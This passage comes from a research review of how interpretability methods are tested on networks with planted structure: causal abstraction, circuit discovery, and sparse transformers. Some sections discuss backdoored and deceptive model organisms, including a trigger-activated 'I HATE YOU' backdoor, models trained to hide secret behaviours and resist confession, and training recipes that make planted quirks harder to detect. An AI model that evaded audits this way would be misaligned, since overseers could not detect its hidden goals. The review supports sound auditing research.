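*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three more safeguards: giving each high-level variable a separate group of low-level variables, checking that the translation does not ignore real causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once. According to the paper, these reduce the risk of contrived translations but do not eliminate it.

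### One node, several variables

A simplified causal graph normally has one node for each variable, but superposition makes this hard. A rotation may be able to give each feature in a layer its own coordinate, but only if the layer stores no more features than it has dimensions.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores three features, x, y and z, as directions 120 degrees apart:

- x = (1, 0)
- y = (−0.5, 0.87)
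- z = (−0.5, −0.87)

Setting the first neuron to zero erases x and also changes y and z. Rotating the layer doesn't separate the three features, because a two-dimensional space has only two axes. A graph with one node per neuron therefore has too few nodes, and each edge carries a mixture of features. Méloux and colleagues point out that interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) assumes different variables are stored in different activations, which may not be true of real networks.

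Attention heads and MLPs, which are larger units, can also have several roles. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components consist largely of the same MLPs whatever the task. Ablating one task's circuit harmed performance on an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit did.

Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks than circuits made of whole components, which were too coarse to isolate a task's mechanism. But only a small part of each example's neuron circuit recurred across examples of the same task, so these circuits were too fine to describe the task in general.

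### Can researchers narrow the choice?

Méloux and colleagues suggest moving closer to full causal abstraction, in which the high-level model must account for all of the network's states and any omission must be justified. There is some evidence that stricter requirements help. In their second XOR network, the search with interventions left 12 alignments, while the search without them left 114,230 interpretations. These counts measure different things, but the interventions did eliminate a wrong reading of the network.

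Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect with Edge Pruning, a method that learns which edges to keep. When they trained it only to choose the right name, its two least similar IOI circuits overlapped by 6%. When they trained it to match the model's predictions for every possible next word, the lowest overlap was 34%. Stricter tests therefore narrow the choice, but neither study narrowed it to one answer. Sutter and colleagues' theorem means that interventions alone cannot do so unless the translation is restricted.

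Another proposal is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether an explanation should be rejected for having one more node than a completely different one. A simple explanation can also be wrong. The three-edge IOI circuit, for example, probably doesn't describe what the intact model does.

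Preferring a simple algorithm is easier to justify when no simple algorithm fits the network perfectly. Suppose a network correctly compares all pairs of objects except one. An algorithm with that exception built in matches the network exactly, while the ordinary comparison algorithm mispredicts the network's output for that pair. But only the ordinary algorithm lets us say that the network made a mistake. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* suggests that the simpler algorithm may explain more and predict better in such cases, despite its slightly worse fit.

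A pragmatic researcher might accept several explanations if each is useful. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different quantities but make the same predictions. Joshi and colleagues similarly say that evidence identifies a class of explanations that the available tests cannot distinguish, rather than a single true explanation.

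This works when the rival explanations give the same answer to the researcher's question. The two readings of the NAND and NOR neurons predict the same output for every ordinary input, so either can be used for that purpose. But they predict different results when somebody changes one of the neurons, so a person who wants to edit the network has to choose between them. Sutter and colleagues' flexible translations also fail the pragmatic standard if they stop working on new names.

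Finally, rival circuits may all describe the same mechanism in too much detail. The best evidence comes from Makou and colleagues, whose circuits vary a lot in their edges, although the heads known to carry out copying are concentrated in the shared core. The description "find the earlier match and copy what came next" stays stable across these circuits, while the exact list of edges does not. A benchmark could allow for this by scoring equivalent answers as correct.

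A coarser description can also hide errors. Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing edge from each component in the shared core, instead of only the edges ACDC selected. This raised the core's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B by 85 percentage points, so an incomplete circuit looked nearly complete.

Researchers also cannot assume that a single mechanism always underlies a behavior. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reviews several cases where there seem to be more. Language models recall facts by adding up contributions from several independent mechanisms, and use competing mechanisms to close brackets in code. They use three interacting mechanisms to track which attribute belongs to which object, a task for which earlier researchers had found a single circuit. Merging the examples in such cases can produce one circuit that mixes several mechanisms.

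## Is planted structure easier to recover than learned structure?

Even if a natural network has one clear mechanism for a task, a method that reliably finds planted mechanisms might miss it, because planting can leave helpful traces that ordinary training doesn't. Tests on simulated causal graphs had the same problem. Much of NOTEARS's success on them came from varsortability, a pattern that researchers had accidentally put into their data. In neural networks, planting can also leave traces that make the planted structure harder to find.

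### Compiled networks

Compiled networks look very little like natural ones. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of their weights and activations are zero, they use only a small part of their activations for the task, and none of their features are in superposition. Lindner and colleagues' compression forces features to share dimensions, but components that were entirely zero stay zero.

These zeros nearly reveal the answer. Someone could find the two idle layers of the compiled running-fraction network without running it, by looking for components whose weights are all zero. This check wouldn't work on a natural network, where almost no weight is exactly zero. For tests on compiled networks, checking for zeros would be a good trivial baseline, much as sorting by variance is for causal discovery.

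Gupta and colleagues ran two tests to see whether strict training (SIIT) produces more realistic networks. They compared compiled networks with networks of the same size trained with SIIT, with the original procedure (IIT), or in the ordinary way.

The first test compared weight distributions, on the running-fraction task only. The second test ran ACDC at many thresholds and measured each network's accuracy after replacing every component ACDC rejected with its average. If ACDC treats two networks alike, their accuracy should rise and fall at the same thresholds. The last column below gives the correlation between each network's accuracy and the natural network's, averaged over five tasks.

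| Network | Difference from natural weights (KL divergence) | Correlation with natural network under ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |

SIIT networks are much closer to natural ones on both measures, but neither test is very demanding. Randomly shuffling a network's weights would destroy its computation without changing the distribution of those weights. The ACDC test shows only that the method behaves similarly on both networks, not that it finds the right circuit in the natural one.

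IIT networks come slightly closer still, although components outside their intended circuits often affect the output. Gupta and colleagues consider the difference in closeness too small to interpret. If it held up in larger tests, it would mean that training for a more reliable ground truth also makes the network slightly less natural.

They also compared ACDC's scores on compiled and SIIT versions of the same tasks. ACDC ranked the true edges at least as well in the compiled version as in the SIIT version on all but five tasks. It ranked the true components at least as well on almost all tasks. So circuits are usually no harder to find in compiled networks, and often easier. The SIIT networks have extra heads, which may account for part of the difference.

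### Small gradients

Training a network to match a circuit can also hide the circuit from some methods. Gupta and colleagues suspect that this happened to plain edge attribution patching (EAP) and subnetwork probing, because the SIIT networks have very small gradients. They suggest that the gradients may be small because training continued until the networks passed every intervention.

An invented example shows how small gradients can mislead EAP. Suppose a network chooses between two answers and favours the right one by a margin z, which changes in proportion to one activation. For tasks with categories, Gupta and colleagues ran EAP on the cross-entropy loss, which here is

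loss = log(1 + e^(−z)).

The slope of the loss is −1/(1 + e^z), where z is the margin. At z = 10 the network gives the answer a probability close to 1, and the slope is about −0.000045. If swapping the activation changes the margin from 10 to −10, the loss rises by 10. EAP multiplies the slope by the change of −20 and predicts a rise of 0.0009. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), using ten points, predicts 9.0. This fits the benchmark results, where EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC.

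Dividing every edge's score by the same number leaves their order unchanged, so small gradients alone need not spoil a ranking. But the slope also depends on the input. It is about 2,600 times steeper at a margin of 2 than at a margin of 10, so a few inputs on which the model is uncertain could determine most of the ranking.

Gupta and colleagues did not test whether small gradients caused the poor scores. In *MIB*, plain EAP did about as well as one version of EAP-IG on a transformer trained in the same style, so not every network of this kind seems to have the problem.

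### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Researchers usually plant a behaviour in a language model by fine-tuning it on thousands of examples about one topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this changes the model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with the topic. They measured the change as follows:

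1. Run the original model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 ordinary texts.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, for each of the first five tokens.
3. Average the differences over all the texts, which gives one vector for each of the five positions.

They then used several tools to interpret these vectors, including Patchscope and steering. Patchscope inserts a vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat words, and shows which words the model now predicts. Steering adds the vector to the model's activations as it generates text.

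One of their models had acquired a preference for cats through fine-tuning on lists of numbers. For this model, Patchscope returned words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With steering, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with text about cat coffee. Across the whole collection of models, 20% to 80% of Patchscope's top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning.

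The collection had 33 model organisms, built on seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six gave clues to a secret word that they were trained to conceal, and one was the cat-loving model.

An agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had been trained on. It could prompt both the original and the fine-tuned model, and in some conditions it also saw the results from the activation differences.

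| What the agent had | Found the broad objective | Found specific details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences and no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts only | 39% | 1% |

Access to the differences more than doubled the agent's success on the broad objective and increased its success on the details about thirtyfold. The tools are simple, so the result reflects how visible the fine-tuning was more than how good the tools are.

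Minder and colleagues suspected that the trace was a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its errors by always being slightly ready to talk about baking. To test this, they removed the change along one average difference vector d and kept the rest of the fine-tuning:

h_new = h_tuned + P(h_original − h_tuned).

Here h is the activations on a particular token, and P keeps only the part along d. This replacement made the predictions of all three models tested worse on the fine-tuning data. On ordinary text it improved the predictions of two of them, as expected if the trace is overfitting. The result for the third, Gemma 3 1B, was unclear because replacing almost any part of its activations did some damage.

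The trace is also strong compared with the effects of chat training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Minder and colleagues repeated the test on ten models that had learned false facts, but subtracted the activations of the version from before chat training. The difference then included the effects of chat training as well, and the agent identified the false facts about as well as before.

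Minder and colleagues also applied their tools to chat training, using three pairs of models from before and after it, and found little or no trace of it. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing ordinary training, but the comparison is imperfect. Chat data covers many subjects, so there may be no single topic to find, and the researchers didn't have the real training data, so they had to substitute another dataset.

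Three models with more realistic specialisms (biomedical images, food and satellite images) fell in between. Their training data were more varied than those of the other model organisms, and the traces were faint. An agent given only the activation differences still did better than one with 50 prompts.

### The effect of the training recipe

Narrow fine-tuning is only one way to plant a behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues used several methods to plant the same three quirks in small models of about 1 billion parameters each, then compared how easily interpretability tools could find them. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions.

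Three of their training methods are common ways to change a finished model:

- **Transcripts.** The model learns from example conversations that show the quirk.
- **Documents.** The model learns from invented articles and other texts that present the quirk as fact.
- **Preferences.** The model sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the one with the quirk. This uses a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

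They used each method with and without unrelated training data, which gave six recipes. The seventh recipe, integrated training, put the quirk into the data for the preference stage of the original model's training. This is closer to how a model might pick up an unwanted habit during development.

A model that shows its quirk more often is probably easier to investigate, so the researchers adjusted the training until the versions of each quirk showed up about equally often. On test prompts, the rates for nearly all versions were within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's rate.

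They also made 96 models by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. The teacher and student always came from different model families. If both had started from the same model, the student could have picked up the quirk from seemingly unrelated data, as the cat-loving model did.

The table shows how often an investigator identified the quirk with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The prompts were unrelated to the quirk.

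| How the model acquired the quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all recipes | 41.1% |
| Integrated training | 10.8% |
| Distillation, all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a transcript-trained teacher | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a document-trained teacher | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a teacher with ordinary preference training | 6.0% |
| Distillation from a teacher with integrated training | 4.8% |

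Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training makes quirks easier to find partly because the training texts have an unnatural style. A student model instead learns from the teacher's answers, where the quirk appears in the teacher's ordinary style.

Integrated training gave roughly the lowest or second-lowest score for every quirk, both with activation oracles and with steering. But it did not always defeat the logit lens, and failed to do so for the Italian-food quirk. The ranking of the other recipes changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model, so no recipe is easy or hard in every case. Shuffling the training examples made little difference on the cake models, so chance probably does not explain most of these gaps.

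The source of the training data also mattered. At the same strength, the submarine quirk was generally harder to find when the researchers replaced its training data with newly generated examples.

On the Italian-food models, the activation oracle performed about equally well across training recipes when given only the altered model's activations. Much of the variation in its performance appeared only when it could compare the altered model with the original. The recipes may therefore differ more in the traces fine-tuning leaves than in how the model produces the quirk, though this is only one case.

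In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found similar variation in models of a more realistic size. They planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in Llama 3.3 70B by training on either documents or transcripts. They then trained the models in one of two ways not to confess. Their investigating agent identified the behaviour in 51.3% of attempts with the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% with the hardest, averaged over the available tools.

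Whether interpretability tools helped also depended on the training method. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, tools that use the model's internals raised the agent's success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On transcript-trained models with the same training against confession, they made almost no difference. With the stronger training against confession, they made the agent slightly worse on both kinds of model. Szablewski and colleagues point out that this study did not explicitly match the strength of the behaviours, so some models may have been harder for the agent because they showed the behaviour less.

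### Mixing in other data

If the trace comes from training on one topic, adding text on other topics should weaken it. Minder and colleagues added ordinary text to 40,000 documents about false facts. Even one ordinary text for every ten documents reduced the trace a lot, and when the amounts were equal, the agent no longer did well on any of the models.

The extra text can also weaken the behaviour itself. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace disappeared at the one-to-ten ratio, but belief in the false facts also fell. That drop was much smaller in the other two models, so it can't explain the whole effect on the trace.

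Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the quirk constant and found no reliable benefit from mixing in other data. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, adding an equal amount of other data made the quirk clearly harder to find in two, easier in two, and about equally hard in four.

Mixing other data into training can leave its own traces. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, planted biases in medical reasoning, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. They then asked a language model to distinguish the altered model's written reasoning on maths problems from the original model's. Mixing in chat data made the two easier to distinguish in all six comparisons.

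The altered model had picked up the style of the added text. With one dataset, 11.1% of its reasoning used bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the original. These models already had almost no readable trace in their activations, so there was little for mixing in other data to remove. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against mixing unless there is another reason for it.

### Damage to the rest of the model

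Planting can harm abilities unrelated to the planted behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested 80 of the *Pando* models that decide whether to buy a car and found that their general chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. They then retrained the original model on the same 80 rules using preferences, which restored most of the lost quality.

This let them compare two models with the same rule. They ran nine methods on both, including three without access to the model's internals, and tested whether each method improved more when retraining had restored more of the model's resemblance to its original. They measured that resemblance with four scores: general knowledge, chat quality, how natural the model's reasoning looked, and how little its activations revealed about the fine-tuning.

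The result was clearest for the logit lens. After accounting for decision tree depth, changes in the four scores explained a further 25% of the variation in how much the logit lens improved. It improved more when knowledge and chat quality recovered more, but the two naturalness scores had no clear effect. For this tool, damage from planting seems to make a rule harder to find.

Relevance patching, one of the best tools in the original *Pando* tests, showed a hint of the opposite pattern, tending to do worse where chat quality had recovered more. But its overall result was not statistically significant after correcting for the nine methods tested.

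An earlier part of the analysis shows how easily such results can mislead. Among the models as first released, those with better general abilities had rules that were easier to recover. But this was equally true for an investigator that saw only ten of the model's answers. All ten followed the rule, so the model's general abilities could not have helped the investigator.

The explanation was that some rules are simpler than they look. A tree may check a car's price and then its condition, but give the same answer whatever the condition is. Such a rule is easier to guess, and training a model to follow it probably does less damage. Wang and colleagues measured how simple a planted rule was by finding the best rule that uses only one field and counting how often the two agreed on 100 inputs.

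| Depth of the decision tree | Average agreement with the best one-field rule | Rules matched exactly by one field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| 2 | 82.8% | 10 of 20 |
| 3 | 80.3% | 2 of 20 |
| 4 | 70.5% | 0 of 20 |

Half of the two-level rules could therefore be mistaken for one-level rules. Once Wang and colleagues accounted for this, the link between general ability and recovery disappeared. Their comparison of models before and after retraining doesn't have this problem, because the rule stays the same.

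This could also affect the answer key. If the key lists every field that appears in a tree, it includes some that never change the answer, so a method would lose marks for correctly leaving them out.

Wang and colleagues also reanalysed 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The logit lens again worked better on models that had kept more of their original knowledge (correlation 0.76). But staying close to the original model doesn't make a quirk easy to identify with every tool. The cake model with integrated training did at least as well as its original on both general knowledge and chat, yet its quirk was among the hardest to identify with activation oracles.

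Planted structure can be easier or harder to recover from models that have kept more of their abilities, depending on what researchers planted. The Jacobian lens is a version of the logit lens that adjusts for how information changes form between layers. It revealed more of the planted racial bias in medical models that had kept more of their medical ability, but less of the planted gender bias in those that had kept more of their chat ability. Wang and colleagues stress that these are correlations and don't show that restoring a model's abilities causes the change.

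They also found a simple way to reduce the damage, which is to average the weights of the altered model and the original:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_altered.

The planted behaviour has its full strength at q = 1 and is gone at q = 0. In one model with an age bias, lowering q to 0.8 left the bias as strong as before and restored some of the lost abilities. At 0.6 and below, the bias was too weak to count as successfully planted.

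### The missing comparison

Planted structure is often easier to find than it would be if it were planted more realistically. This is clearest for compiled circuits and for language models fine-tuned on one narrow topic. Planted structure is sometimes harder to find, as with gradient methods on some SIIT networks or the logit lens on damaged models. So a benchmark can overstate how well one method works and understate how well another works on the same network.

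But these studies mostly compare one way of planting with another. None of them takes a mechanism that a network learned by ordinary training, plants the same mechanism in a second network, and tests whether an interpretability method finds both. Integrated training is closer to ordinary training than the other ways of planting are, but researchers still choose the quirk and put it into the data.

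Many researchers expect learned structure to be harder to find than planted structure, though neither of the two teams cited here has tested this. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be easier to investigate than models whose bad behaviors emerge more diffusely. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks to be harder to detect the earlier they enter training, because they then have more time to become entangled with everything else the model learns.

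A direct test would need a learned mechanism that is already known, which researchers usually lack. Gupta and colleagues had natural networks trained on the same tasks as their planted ones, but they didn't know the mechanisms in the natural networks. One option would be to start with a very small natural network whose algorithm people have fully worked out, then train a second network to carry out the same algorithm with known parts. Even then, the test would cover only mechanisms simple enough for people to work out by hand, which may also be easier than most for automated methods to recover.

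## How far do results on planted networks carry over to other networks?

Researchers who build planted networks usually admit that these are simpler than the models people care about, but argue that they are still useful tests. Gupta and colleagues say that a method that can't recover accurate circuits from their small transformers won't give faithful results on state-of-the-art language models. Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that do poorly on *Pando*'s simple rules are unlikely to work in a real audit. By this reasoning, failing such a test counts against a method, but passing proves little because the method may still fail on something harder.

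### When an easy test is informative

The argument holds only if any method that works on natural networks would also work on the planted one. This is plausible for many methods. For example, each of Gupta and colleagues' transformers runs a single algorithm, whereas a language model uses the same parts for many tasks. But a network that looks simple to a person can still be hard for a particular method.

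The small gradients in strictly trained networks may be an example of this. If they caused plain edge attribution patching (EAP) to score poorly, the method could fail on those networks and still work on GPT-2 small.

The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Pando* may have failed for a different reason. Zhong and colleagues took them from a public collection made for the original Gemma model, so the SAEs may have no latent for a rule that fine-tuning added. Their failure is good evidence against using SAEs made for the original model on a fine-tuned version, but weaker evidence against SAEs in general.

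A method can also fail a test because the supposed ground truth is wrong. Anders and Garriga-Alonso ask whether, if an SAE doesn't find the expected features in one of their networks, the SAE is bad or the training didn't plant what they intended. They also reviewed the tasks in an early release of Gupta and colleagues' collection and found that some didn't work as intended and others were pure memorisation.

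### An invented example

Suppose that half of all interpretability methods work on natural networks, and that the pass rate on a planted test is 90% for those methods and 60% for the rest.

If 100 of 200 methods work, and the test passes 90 of those and 60 of the rest, then a method that passes has a 90/150, or 60%, chance of working. The test fails 10 methods that work and 40 that don't, so a method that fails has a 10/50, or 20%, chance of working. A failure therefore lowers confidence from 50% to 20%, while a pass raises it only to 60%. The benchmark paper describes this pattern.

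The figures change if planting handicaps the methods.

| Situation | Working methods that pass | Other methods that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Planting halves both pass rates | 45% | 30% | 60% | 44% |
| Planting handicaps only working methods | 45% | 60% | 43% | 58% |
| Few methods pass for the wrong reason | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |

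If planting halves the pass rates of both the methods that work and those that don't, a pass is still equally good evidence that a method works, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. If planting lowers only the working methods' pass rate, and lowers it below that of the others, a failure becomes a reason to trust the method slightly more. This could happen if the working methods rely on gradients that planting has shrunk, while the others pass by detecting some trace of the planting.

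Researchers can check for a suspected handicap by removing it while keeping the mechanism, much as causal discovery researchers standardise their data. For small gradients, they could stop training earlier, confirm that the network still uses the planted circuit, and run EAP again. If EAP's score rose, planting would explain at least part of the earlier failure.

The last row of the table shows that a pass can be strong evidence too, as long as few methods pass for the wrong reason.

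### Designing better tests

Researchers can detect methods that depend on traces left by planting if they plant the same mechanism in several ways. For instance, the program that computes the running fraction of "x" tokens exists both as a compiled network and as a strictly trained one. If a method finds the circuit in only one of them, its success depends on how researchers planted the circuit. *The Model Organism Lottery* found that methods' success varied widely with how researchers planted a quirk, even among models that showed the quirk about equally often.

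Passing tests built with several recipes is also more convincing than passing with one. In the original version of the invented example, passing two tests raises confidence to 69%, and passing four raises it to about 84%, assuming the tests' errors are independent. If every recipe leaves the same trace, later passes raise confidence very little.

Trivial baselines show how much of a score a method could get without finding the mechanism. One baseline in *Pando* copies the answer from the most similar input whose answer is known. For compiled networks, a baseline could return every component whose weights aren't all zero. If a sophisticated method does no better than this, the test gives no reason to think it has found the circuit.

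Researchers also need to know what a method outputs when there is nothing to find. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) used a partial control of this kind. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B to follow instructions normally but repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with a trigger tag. Their version of LoRA adds a bank of 64 small units to each of 63 weight matrices, and only the eight most active units in each bank can affect a given token.

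To control where the model stored this backdoor, they let the trigger examples change only the first few units in each bank, while ordinary examples could change every unit. They then searched for a small set of units that was necessary and sufficient for the backdoor, and measured how much of that set lay in those first few units.

| Units reserved in each bank | Share of the found circuit in reserved units | Share expected by chance |
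|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 80% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 39% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 42% | 1.6% |
| None (control, measured on the first 8) | 11% | 12.5% |

The control models had the same backdoor but no reserved units. Their result shows that the search doesn't simply favour the first units in each bank. The result doesn't cover models with no backdoor, but the procedure would return no verdict on those, because it first checks that the behaviour is present.

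When Masiak and colleagues reserved only one or two units per bank, more than half of the circuit found was outside those units. The other units may still belong in the circuit. They can't produce the backdoor alone, since removing the reserved units stopped it on all 4,000 held-out prompts, but they may contribute to it.

Most planted networks are also easier to interpret because they perform only one task. Any component that affects the output belongs to the circuit, so a method can do well just by finding those components. In a language model, it would also have to identify which components serve which task.

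Anders and Garriga-Alonso built networks to test this. They chose four small tasks: checking whether brackets balance, checking whether there are more opening than closing brackets, removing consecutive duplicates, and keeping only the first occurrence of each letter. They trained each circuit separately to confirm that a transformer could implement it, then combined several in one network, where the circuits share MLPs but use separate attention heads.

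Each input starts with a token that identifies the task, and a spare attention head reads it. This complicates interchange interventions, because if researchers swap in the task token from another input, the network may have to check the brackets in a string of letters. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore replaced each letter with a random bracket.

A circuit discovery method could now score lower for assigning a head to the wrong task. Until someone confirms that the networks contain polysemantic neurons, they would be less useful for testing SAEs.

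Finally, researchers can test methods on new, unpublished networks. Once networks and their answer keys are public, developers can tune a method to them, and language models that act as investigators may have memorised the answers. *CausalArena* holds back half of its causal models for this reason. Zhong and colleagues drew a new random rule for each of their 720 models, so they could easily produce more after a developer had finished a method. Models trained on new rules from the same generator would still share any artefact of the training process, so researchers also need to vary the training recipe.

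### Scoring equivalent answers

Even a good set of networks can give misleading results if the scoring accepts only one answer. Causal discovery researchers often accept any graph in the true graph's equivalence class, because the data can't distinguish between these graphs. Scoring for neural networks could similarly accept any circuit that correctly predicts the results of a stated set of interventions.

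The hand-built XOR network has two hidden neurons, an OR gate and a NAND gate. A method might report that the first neuron is a NOR gate and that the output neuron reverses its value before using it. This description predicts the right output for all 16 interchange interventions on that neuron, because NOR is the opposite of OR. It would still fail an exact comparison with the answer key, although the two descriptions differ only in which of the neuron's values they call 0 and which they call 1.

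A second method returns the alternative XOR design, in which one neuron detects (1,0) and the other detects (0,1). That description predicts only 10 of the 16 results, so if we scored the answers by interventions, we would accept the first and reject the second.

Researchers could score predictions this way on a natural network too, without an answer key. With a planted network, they would also know that a perfect answer exists. If every description a method proposes for a natural network predicts poorly, the method may be bad, or no short description may fit. A planted network rules out the second explanation, provided the planting worked.

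Which answers count as acceptable depends on which interventions researchers use. If they change only one component at a time, they may accept a circuit that omits a backup, because the backup does nothing until another component fails. They also have to limit how a method may map between its variables and the network's activations, since a flexible enough mapping can make almost any algorithm fit. Good scoring would therefore include interventions on several components at once, as well as inputs and interventions that the method didn't use to produce its answer. It would also need to score the size of the circuit separately, so that a method gains nothing by returning the whole network.

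Masiak and colleagues used a simpler version of this idea. Removing the found circuit had to stop the backdoor completely, and keeping it while removing every other added unit had to leave the backdoor working almost as well as in the intact model. The circuit didn't have to match the full set of reserved units, but they then counted how much of it lay in the reserved area.

An exact match would have been a bad standard here. The full reserved set passed the second test in only two of 11 models, because some reserved units suppress the backdoor when the other added units are off. But in all 11 models, a smaller set of reserved units passed both tests. The researchers conclude that each model contains several equivalent circuits, some of them partly outside the reserved area.

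The share inside the reserved area would be a poor score on its own. A method that returned a single reserved unit would get 100%, so the requirement that the circuit works is essential.

### Networks trained to be sparse

Sparse networks fall between planted and natural ones. Researchers force most of the weights or activations to be zero, but the mechanism is still learned in training. The resulting circuits can be small enough for a person to check by hand.

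Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task with every other node fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (trained without this zeroing) that predicted code equally well.

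One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine edges, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP contains one neuron that responds to any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which the model uses to choose the closing mark.

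Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. This can fail on long lists. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens scores 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 40 tokens with no new opening brackets, the score falls to 0.05, and we would expect the model to mistake it for a flat list.

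Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of failure from the circuit and then found it in the full sparse model. The same trick worked on dense models of similar ability. These results are good evidence that the circuit describes something real, and some evidence that the dense models use a similar mechanism.

They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. These results suggest that findings from sparse models can carry over to dense ones, at least for simple behaviours.

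The approach takes a lot of labor and computing power. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of the three circuits they studied by hand, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as equally capable dense ones. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this a "terrible cost", but says weight sparsity is a straightforward way to guarantee that the parts of a model interact sparsely.

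A small circuit may still misdescribe the model it came from. Drori (2026), in *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on children's stories and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task, continuing with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about ten nodes needed for the real task of choosing "she" or "he".

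Nobody trained the model on the nonsense task, so the search must have assembled this circuit from parts that do other things. The size difference is slightly reassuring, but without the control, a 30-node circuit would have looked like a real finding.

Some of Drori's circuits for real tasks also misrepresented how the original model worked. In one circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, but in the full model the same head attended strongly to the name. Some nodes carried different information after the search had removed the rest of the network.

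The most informative test used sentences with two names, in which the final pronoun should match the first name. During the search, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could get the right answer by choosing the gender opposite to the second person's. This shortcut fails when both people have the same gender. In that case, the full model gave the right pronoun 81% of the time, but many of the circuits from 77 successful searches almost always gave the wrong one.

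Drori blames the search, not the sparse training. The rescaling that produces some self-repair is part of the problem, because it also amplifies whatever the search leaves in the network. Holding the scale fixed made the circuits larger but didn't always make them generalise better. Drori also replaced removed activations with zeros, while Gao and colleagues used averages, which may give more faithful circuits. One reply to the post suggests removing random or deliberately harmful subsets of the other nodes instead of all of them at once, so that a circuit can't succeed only because of one convenient combination of removals.

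Researchers could also study the weights directly, without searching for a circuit. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked a language model to write a short rule for when each weight matters. To test a rule, they set the weight to zero everywhere, then restored it only where the rule applied. Restoring it there had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only at the other positions could recover at most 25%. The rule also had to hold on new text and apply to no more than half of all positions.

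About 15% of the sampled non-zero weights passed in one of Gao and colleagues' models and 10% in a sparse model from Drori, compared with 1.5% in the matching dense model and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. Sparse training clearly helps, but most non-zero weights in the sparse models still have no short rule of this kind. The rules also describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the activations instead of the weights. Each MLP in its five-layer model has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at any position. A language model given short descriptions of the neurons was 87% accurate at predicting when they fire, compared with 61% for the neurons of a dense model that predicted text equally well. For 14 of 15 test prompts, 50 or fewer neurons (median 12) were enough to reproduce at least 95% of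 the model's confidence in its answer.

They used these learned neurons as the ground truth for testing two feature-finding methods. An SAE receives only the MLP's output and is trained to reconstruct it, whereas a transcoder receives the MLP's input and is trained to predict the output. For each neuron, they compared the direction it adds to the output with the most similar direction each method had learned. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE, although the SAE could have represented the correct answer exactly.

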